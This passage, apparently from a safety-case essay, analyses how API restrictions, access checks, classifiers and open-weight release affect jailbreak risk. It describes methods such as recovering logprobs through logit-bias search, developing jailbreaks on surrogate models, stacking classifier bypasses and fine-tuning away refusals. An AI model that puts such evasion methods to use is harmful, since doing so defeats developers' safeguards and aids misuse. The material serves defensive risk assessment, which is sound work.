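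Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of attacking without logprobs. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that mapping the subspace containing its logits would cost about $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without. These figures are rough. The higher one assumes eight queries per token, whereas a simple binary search at the stated precision would take about 27, and the best method in Carlini and colleagues took fewer than four. The cost also protects the model only until someone pays it, because they can then publish the map. Anyone with the map can use the logits of about 4,000 tokens to calculate those of the other 96,000.

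An attacker who wants a jailbreak needs much less than every token's logprob. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to recover a single token's logprob by finding the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token, and notes that OpenAI's API offered what this method requires. In the sun example, "Sorry" leads "The" by 3, so any bias above 3 on "The" changes the printed word. Finding that gap to within 0.01, in a range from 0 to 100, takes 14 queries. The guided search that took 200 queries with logprobs would therefore take at most 2,800 with this method, far fewer than the 6.25 million for an attacker who sees only the most likely token.

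Removing logit bias as well closes this route. In 2025, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, listed both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full logits from an API without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings could leak them, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Anthropic's API has rejected non-default temperatures since Claude Opus 4.7, though the company gave no reason in its release notes.

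*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists which models return logprobs:

| Model | Released | Logprobs per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
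| All Claude models | – | None |

The OpenAI rows depend on whether reasoning is on. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, programmers got logprobs from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off, and one of them later got 20 per position from GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, the error message reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which describes the limit but gives no safety reason for it. The table gives no reason for Google's withdrawal either.

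It is less clear whether newer models return logprobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no way to turn reasoning off, and EvoLink, which sells model access, reports that Astra rejects requests for logprobs. OpenAI's *Model guidance* also rules out turning reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Sol, but OpenAI allows it for GPT-6.1 Terra, so Terra may still return logprobs. The table doesn't cover Gemini 4.

### Prefilling

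Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling in new models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the change in one sentence and give no reason or measured effect. Claude Fable 5, released in June, also rejects prefilled answers.

There is a good argument that this made Claude safer, whatever the motive. Prefilling had worked on every Claude model that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2024, and an attacker can't use a feature the API rejects. But the gain is smaller than that 100% success rate suggests, because some attackers would have found another method. The change also didn't apply to older models. In October 2026, Anthropic was still warning customers that code that used prefilling with Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5. A safety case for everything the company offers has to include Haiku 4.5, even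 though a case for one new model doesn't.

### Hidden reasoning

In May 2025, Anthropic began returning summaries of Claude's reasoning, with the full version encrypted. Several models released since April 2026, starting with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, show no reasoning by default. The API never returns Fable 5's raw reasoning. Fable 5 also has a refusal category for attempts to extract its reasoning. Anthropic bases this category on its terms of service, which prohibit reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs.

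Customers still handle the encrypted reasoning, because their programs send it back with each new message so that Claude can build on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule added in 2026, under which the API checks whether the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of reasoning. If they have, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option. The rule covers accounts created from 31 August 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released in November. Four models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also tie the reasoning to the account that produced it or to linked accounts.

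A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic says it restricted this to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. It adds that a model trained this way can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Tying reasoning to an account also protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue under a new account after a ban. According to the technical version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API can also ignore reasoning from another account that is no longer in good standing.

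Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, but it hasn't reported whether distillation fell afterwards. The rules do little against an ordinary jailbreak, where the attacker wants an answer and doesn't need the reasoning behind it. Hiding the reasoning may help more against jailbreaks, since several of the open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested put the harmful text in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer.

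### Checks on who can use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to invited organisations, which used it for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks, and the company cited the model's hacking ability as its reason for the restriction. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to all customers with safety classifiers, and gave Glasswing participants Claude Mythos 5. By November, it was offering Mythos 5.2 to organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes, while everyone else could use Fable 5.2, which has the same capabilities.

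OpenAI used identity checks rather than invitations to control access to its cyber programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an AI-written news report, dates the programme to 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes an April plan in which the company argued against limiting advanced models to a small group of approved organisations and proposed tiered access for government bodies, smaller infrastructure providers and companies that protect many users.

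OpenAI's programme gives vetted users models that are more permissive as well as more capable. An attacker who steals a vetted account, or passes the checks under false pretences, may hardly need a jailbreak. In the earlier worked example, there are ten attempts per year and the safeguards take 40 days to evade. If the checks wrongly admitted one attacker in five, and those admitted faced no safeguards, expected successes would rise from 0.37 to 0.44 per year. If the checks admitted one in 50, the rise would be less than 0.01. A safety case for tiered access therefore needs estimates of how often the checks fail and how long each tier's safeguards take to evade.

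### Raising costs, removing signals and excluding people

The API changes of 2024 raised the cost of each attempt. Withdrawing both logprobs and logit bias removes a signal altogether, so an attacker must instead count how often each wording works. Limiting Mythos Preview to invited organisations reduced the number of people who could attempt an attack.

Excluding people and making the search harder can be equally effective at reducing the chance that anyone finds a jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 people search for one, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. Excluding 900 of them lowers it to 39%, which is still substantial. Keeping all 1,000 but making the search hard enough to cut each person's chance to 0.05% also lowers it to 39%.

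Once somebody has found a jailbreak, withdrawing logprobs does not stop someone who buys its text from using it. Excluding people from the model stops them from using jailbreaks as well as finding them. Ending prefilling also blocks use, but only of attacks that depend on prefilling.

| Restriction | What it does to an attacker | Evidence of a security gain |
|---|---|---|
| API changes after the 2024 extraction work | Raises the cost of stealing model details | Measured by outsiders: the attack is about ten times cheaper with both features (Carlini and colleagues) |
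| No logprobs or logit bias | Removes the graded score for failed attempts | Indirect: the score made jailbreak searches far more successful on older models |
| No prefilling | Removes control of the answer's opening | Indirect: the attack worked on earlier Claude models, but nobody has reported the change in overall success |
| Hidden reasoning | Removes text that may contain harmful details | Argument, with some support from tests of open-weight models |
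| Reasoning tied to account and conversation | Raises the cost of distillation | Argument only |
| Invitations and identity checks | Reduces the number of people who can try | Argument only, and dependent on how well the checks work |

A developer could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by giving one red team a restricted feature, withholding it from another of similar skill, and comparing how long each spends on evasion. The difference would show what the restriction adds to E(r), the time an attacker spends on evasion, which is the number a safety case needs.

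### Ways around the restrictions

Limits on each account aren't enough to stop a well-organised group, because it can open many accounts. Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake ones.

Attackers can also buy access through a reseller. One reseller, APIYI, advertises GPT-6 Astra at full price through an official channel and at half price through one it calls "reverse-engineered". This shows that unofficial access is on sale, though not that anyone has used it to cause harm. Because buyers deal with the reseller, they may never go through the developer's identity checks.

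Intermediaries also complicate enforcement, because banning a reseller's account cuts off all its honest customers. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let resellers identify the customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can ban one customer without cutting off the rest. This should help with cooperative resellers, but one that sells access against the rules has no reason to report its customers accurately.

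Exempting older accounts from a restriction also creates a gap. Anthropic's check on edited conversations exempted older accounts using Fable 5.1, so a new customer might have avoided it by going through an intermediary with an old account. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, told its customers that enforcement through its service varied. Anthropic removed the exemption for Fable 5.2.

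Restrictions can also differ between cloud hosts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the 710 model endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter and got logprobs from 164, or 23%. Azure and Fireworks AI returned five per position, xAI returned eight, and other providers returned 20. The removal of prefilling did reach Google's cloud, where a user reports Claude sessions failing with the new error (*Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum). But Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* shows that Amazon's service still accepts an older computer-use tool that Anthropic's own API rejects. This difference shows why a developer that claims to have removed a feature should check every host, even though the tool itself isn't a safeguard.

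### What legitimate users and researchers lose

Most people who used these features weren't attackers. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to make Claude produce data in a fixed format or stay in character. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed prefilling without a transition period. Anthropic recommended replacing it with structured outputs, which guarantee a chosen format, or rewritten prompts. Structured outputs replace the most common use fairly well but don't help customers who prefilled an answer to set its tone.

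Programs that shorten or edit long conversations break under the rules on stored reasoning. Customers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped, but they may then pay for many more output tokens because Claude has to work without it. Anthropic has added ways to summarise a conversation and to change the available tools partway through. It points out that leaving earlier messages unchanged also makes requests cheaper and faster.

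Identity checks take up honest users' time and do not always benefit them. In the discussion thread *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, one user reported that completing OpenAI's verification seemed to unlock nothing in the API or coding models.

Outside researchers may have lost the most from the withdrawal of logprobs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed the probability of particular actions to test whether AI agents were relying on information they should have ignored. In July 2026, only two of the closed models tried, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, returned usable logprobs, and even those allowed only a weaker test based on yes-or-no answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a similar limit. Its method suits open-weight models best, and estimating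 probabilities by repeated sampling gives up the method's main advantage, speed.

Restricting logits also makes it harder to check whether a developer has changed a model. Finlayson and colleagues show that an outsider with full logits can tell a new hidden prompt from a complete retraining, because only retraining changes the subspace that the logits occupy. They considered such uses valuable enough to justify leaving APIs unchanged. I would give that argument less weight for a model with dangerous capabilities, where logits could shorten a search for jailbreaks. A developer could still give logits to approved auditors.

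For some purposes, researchers can ask a model how confident it is. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that this now works well when one model grades another's answers. With better instructions, the average gap between GPT-5.4's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 12.7% to 9.1% on a test of factual consistency. But stated confidence can't replace logprobs in a safety test that must measure the probability of a rare harmful opening.

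## Do attacks found on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see a hosted model's logprobs can download an open-weight model, see everything inside it and look for jailbreaks there. If a jailbreak found this way also works on the hosted model, the attacker needs only query access to use it. Measured success rates for transferred attacks range from 0% to 100%, depending on the models and the kind of attack.

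### Searching on a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that the attacker controls and uses to develop attacks on a different model. In the sun example, an attacker would use a surrogate's gradients to find a wording that lowers the score for "Sorry", then paste that wording into the hosted model. The search might take a million tries, but the hosted model's developer sees only the last few, so the account bans that made UK AISI's query-only attack look expensive would hardly affect this attacker. The attack is worth the effort only if the hosted model is more capable than the surrogate, since otherwise the attacker could just misuse the surrogate.

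Researchers first studied transfer on image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues (2016) and Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that small changes to an image that fooled one classifier often fooled others too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed transfer between language models with GCG, which uses gradients to find a nonsensical suffix to add to a harmful request. They developed suffixes on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) puts their success rates at over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

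GCG suffixes transfer much less well to newer models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. But the paper's own method succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 19% to GPT-5, so a model that completely resists one transfer method may still be vulnerable to another.

### Why attacks transfer

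One explanation is shared training data. Models that learn from similar text learn to respond to the same inputs in similar ways, even if they work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate this with a simple model that computes a score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where x is the input, φ(x) is the model's internal representation of it, and w is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out when the two are multiplied, so both models give the same score for every input, and any text that fools one fools the other. Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation. The first model's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which can be very different. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest attack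 on the first model has, on average, about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and half the time it pushes the score the wrong way.

Experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the raw image transferred well between them, but changes to the internal layers mostly didn't. Similarly, "soft prompts", which are numbers fed straight into a language model in place of words, jailbroke the model they were made for but almost never another. The researchers didn't vary the training data, so the experiments are better evidence that text attacks transfer than that shared data is the reason.

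The same distinction may explain why image jailbreaks have transferred so badly between models that read both images and text. These models convert an image into internal numbers, so an image acts more like a change to the representation than like a piece of text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models. Their images jailbroke every model they were optimised against but had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once.

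The image attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model, and only partially. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, the score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight near-copies of a target together worked almost as well as attacking the target itself. Newer image attacks haven't done much better on leading models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 26% success on GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. A safety case can reasonably give transferred image attacks little weight, unless near-copies of the model are public.

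Attacks may also transfer because models come to represent text in similar ways internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak attempts on each of 20 open-weight models. They measured how similar two models were by checking how often both placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. The more similar the models, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every very similar pair shared vulnerabilities, and so did some dissimilar pairs. This is only a correlation, and similar models often share training data too, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

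Distillation provides stronger evidence because it directly changes how similar two models are. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in refusals the imitator had written before. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks from the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated after this training.

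Developers would struggle to catch this with a classifier that looks for harmful requests, because the 52,000 queries were harmless. Rules against distillation could help, but hiding a model's reasoning would not be enough, since this training used ordinary answers. The experiment used models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain against a much larger hosted model.

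The surrogate's own defences also seem to matter, and an attacker who wants to break a well-defended model should probably develop the attack on a surrogate that is also well defended. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. For image classifiers, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks developed on defended surrogates did better, on average, against defended targets.

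### Transfer to current models

Two studies tried attacks developed on open-weight models against leading closed ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) selected the 40 most harmful attacks it had found on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) developed its attacks using gradients on Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

| Surrogate | Target | Success on target |
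|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% |

Claude models were the most resistant in both studies, but some attacks still worked on them. The 17.5% for Opus 4.7 is 7 attacks out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 32%. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, but the attacks worked just as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so having the same developer can't be the main reason they transferred.

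Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used no gradients or logprobs. Their search relied on the text of the surrogate's answers, which another model scored for harm, so the surrogate's main advantage was that nobody could ban them from using it. The finished attacks need an API that lets the user write both sides of an earlier conversation, which a chat window normally doesn't allow.

Some of the Qwen attacks' success may not come from transfer. Wu and colleagues started from prompts written by a model they had trained for the purpose, and about 18% of those already worked on the surrogate before any optimisation. To measure what optimising on the surrogate adds, researchers also have to test the unoptimised prompts on the target.

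The clearest successful transfer is in *Security Stress Test* (2026), where Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reused a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that had circulated on social media. They sent it unchanged to the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused every direct request in their test, but with the jailbreak it complied in 100% of cases across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attack required only control of the user's message and about 15 minutes of effort, and the model kept nearly all its ability under the jailbreak. DeepSeek could have found this vulnerability before release by testing the new model with known jailbreaks for the previous one.

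But attacks don't always carry over from one version to the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, searched automatically for attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, then tried each generation's attacks on the others. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks got harmful answers from the model they were developed on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did so from another generation. Many of these attacks were weak even on the original model, whereas the DeepSeek jailbreak was already known to work, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

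Mitra's results also depend on what counts as success. When replayed on Gemma 3, 44% to 46% of the attacks avoided a refusal, but only 4.5% to 6.7% produced output the judge labeled harmful. Across all the generations, counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. Even the stricter count is uncertain, because a larger judge model agreed with only 74% of the harmful labels it checked.

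The way published attacks are selected can make transfer look rarer than it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt injection competition whose organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen but on no closed model. They presumably published these because they were safe to share, so the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks on Qwen transfer. In the same competition, some attack strategies worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

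The idea behind an attack may transfer more often than its exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely shared jailbreaks, so they reworked the underlying techniques into new text. They didn't optimise this text for any particular model, so their leaderboard is a kind of transfer test, which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood.

### Classifiers the attacker has never seen

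Most of the success rates above were probably measured on requests that no specialised classifier covered. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, for example, used a general collection of harmful requests, while the strongest classifiers focus on a few areas such as biological weapons.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested transfer against a complete set of safeguards. They protected the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with input and output classifiers based on Google's Gemma 2. A standard persuasion technique failed on every clearly harmful test request. The researchers then developed a separate bypass for each layer and combined them. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of requests when they had query access to the system and a signal showing which layer had blocked each attempt.

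The transfer version of the attack used classifier bypasses developed on a surrogate system, which had simpler classifiers built from a different model. It succeeded on 33% of requests. In both versions, a request counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked.

The 33% is probably a little high for an attacker who has had no contact with the target. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose their best bypasses by testing them on the target's individual components. They argue that an attacker could instead test on the whole system, but that would take extra queries. The target was also fairly weak, since its classifiers were general-purpose models with written instructions rather than models trained for the job. But the researchers made the attack harder by setting the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most customers would accept.

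The transfer version used much less computing and sent the target far fewer queries. It took 15 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip, compared with 507 for the version with query access. At an assumed $3 per hour, that is $45 instead of about $1,500. An attacker who tried 60 requests 40 times each would send at most 2,400 queries and get answers to about 20 of the requests. Even if the classifiers flagged every query, the attacker would lose only 48 accounts under the bans in the earlier example. Those accounts would cost $240, compared with $33,000 for UK AISI's attack.

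The transferred bypass worked only when the output classifier checked the whole answer at once, so the attack would have failed against one that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. The 33% shows that attackers can develop a bypass for classifiers they haven't seen, but a developer shouldn't use it as an estimate for a system that screens answers as the model writes them.

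An attacker can also try to build a better surrogate by copying the hidden classifier. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes copies trained on responses from three hosted systems, including ChatGPT. Given one blocked and one allowed input, the ChatGPT copy would rate the blocked one as riskier 88% to 96% of the time. Predicting a classifier's decisions is easier than getting past it, though. The attacker also has to send many suspicious queries to collect the training data, and the developer can see them.

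McKenzie and colleagues recommend making safeguards unlike anything an attacker can download. A developer could train its classifiers on private data, start from an unpublished model, and avoid releasing anything closely related to either. They also recommend making every refusal look the same, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked them. Identical refusals would hinder the attack that reached 71%, but not the transfer version, which didn't use that information.

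A developer has to test the whole system to learn how often a transferred attack gets past every layer, because multiplying the success rates for each layer can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack has a 17.5% chance of getting past the model and a 5% chance of getting past the classifiers. If the two are independent, it gets past both 0.9% of the time. If every attack that beats the classifiers also beats the model, it gets past both 5% of the time. The rate could also be close to zero, because a bypass for one layer can make the attack on another fail. McKenzie and colleagues saw some of this effect when their classifier bypasses made the persuasion technique less effective on the model itself.

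### Why an average transfer rate isn't enough

Attackers usually have more than one attack to try. Suppose an attacker has developed 100 attacks on a surrogate, and each has a 2% chance of working on the target. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the target is so different from the surrogate that no attack transfers, and that otherwise each attack has a 4% chance of working. Each attack's overall chance is still 2%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attacks works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), or 49%. In the most extreme case, there is a 2% chance that every attack works and a 98% chance that none does.

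| Attacks tried | Independent, 2% each | Even chance of 0% or 4% each | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 2% |

In general, the probability that at least one of n attacks works is

1 − E[(1 − q)ⁿ]

where q is the success rate on a given target and E is the average over the targets it might be. For a fixed average rate, the more q varies between targets, the lower this probability. Real transfer rates do vary a lot. In one experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a single suffix had success rates from 0% to 100% on different models.

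The 49% is an average over two kinds of target, so it should not reassure a developer, who has only one kind. The attacker with 100 attacks succeeds 98% of the time on a vulnerable target and never on the other kind. The developer can find out which kind it has by running the attacks itself. If any of 100 representative attacks works, the target is certainly vulnerable. If they all fail, the chance that it is vulnerable falls from 50% to 1.7%.

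Successes can also be concentrated on certain requests, as Ball and colleagues found for suffixes within a single model. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and has ten transferred attacks for each, with an average success rate of 17.5%. If every attempt is independent, the novice can expect answers to about 51 requests. If the same 17.5% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the novice gets 10 or 11 answers, however many attacks they try.

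### What a developer could measure

A developer could create attacks on the best public models, used as surrogates for its own, then run those attacks against its complete system and count how many get harmful answers. It should report the success rate for each surrogate and each request, because an attacker will use the surrogate that works best. The test should also include attacks that worked on the developer's previous models, and the surrogates should include any open-weight models it has released. The developer could also train a surrogate on its own model's answers to harmless requests, as an attacker might.

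The test needs to be large. By the rule of three, if 300 transferred attacks all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of such attacks would work. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attacks would have a 63% chance that at least one works. To bring that chance below 5% with the same confidence, nearly 6,000 attacks would all have to fail. This is practical if a program generates the attacks and screening each one takes only a few requests, but it is probably too many for a human red team.

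The results will also go out of date when a better surrogate appears. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. A model with no close public equivalent at launch may therefore have one while it is still in use. The safety case could commit the developer to repeating the test whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model or publishes a better transfer method.

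## What changes when the weights are published or stolen?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, accounts and logs that its developer built around it. A safety case for a hosted model therefore loses most of its support once the weights are published or stolen.

| Safeguard | What happens once others hold the weights |
|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
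| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Gone, because users need no account with the developer |
| Patches | The developer can publish a fixed version, but the old one keeps circulating |
| Withdrawal | Impossible for copies that people have already downloaded |
| Refusal training | Still in the file, but retraining or editing can remove it |
| Missing knowledge | May persist, because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned |

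Even simple jailbreaks keep working on published or stolen weights because the developer can't patch those copies. Struppek and colleagues needed 15 to 150 minutes for each of their three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and all three worked on at least 98% of requests in every domain. DeepSeek can block these attacks on its own service, but they will work on the published weights for as long as anyone runs them.

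A very large model is expensive to run, which gives some protection. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting three eight-chip servers at $3 per chip per hour would cost $72 an hour, so a novice's $30,000 would last about 17 days. But a novice can avoid most of this cost by paying a company that already hosts the model.

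### Which claims fail

Publishing the weights undermines all three claims that the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on. One of them, that the safeguards stay in place throughout the deployment, is false for an open model.

The claim that the safeguards keep the risk below the threshold fails more gradually, because somebody first has to remove the model's refusals, which takes skill and computing power. Once that person shares the edited copy, everyone else can evade the safeguards with almost no effort. In the worked example, expected successes would rise from 0.37 per year with the 40-day safeguards to 0.72, the same as with no safeguards.

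The remaining claim is that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known pathway. A developer might still defend this claim, but its original test results cover only the version it released. It would also have to consider every version that other people could make, including with training methods that don't exist yet.

### Can hostile fine-tuning make the model dangerous?

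The most direct argument for open release is that the model couldn't give dangerous help even after an attacker retrained it, which is known as an inability case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

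The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The retrained version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on the other internal biology tests. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average.

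The hacking training produced only a small gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which a few more hacking exercises didn't fix. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 tries at each. An attacker would probably get caught long before that on a live system, but could keep going if they were searching for flaws in downloaded software. With the weights, they would also have no account for a provider to ban.

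OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach this level even after fine-tuning. The margin may have been small. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss-120b, it treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry.

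This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measures what an attacker could do with the model. It is still a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used simple tools and didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with more data, better tools or the missing texts might get further.

Further training can make a model with public weights much better at hacking. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, and describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 trained further with substantially more computing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. So the weak gains from hacking training on gpt-oss don't show that such training always fails.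 Few attackers could match Moonshot's resources, but a rival company or a state might.

The joint US and British tests of K3 in July would also have been a poor guide to its successor, K3.1 Pro. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. A developer could have cited that gap in a safety case for K3, but would have needed new tests for K3.1 Pro three months later.

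### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to make the model's inability harder to reverse by removing dangerous material from the data before training starts. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, so an attacker only has to undo that training. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

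To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing.

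The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about biology used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They scored somewhat higher on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess from the wording of the options.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any alternative tested. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, generally fail within several hundred steps.

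That resistance is large compared with other defences, but small compared with what an attacker could afford. Each attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which costs about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that longer training would cost little, and suggest that the main obstacle would be getting good data. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This is reassuring about a lone novice, but less so about a group with its own experts. If such a group published its retrained model, others could use it without paying for the data or training.

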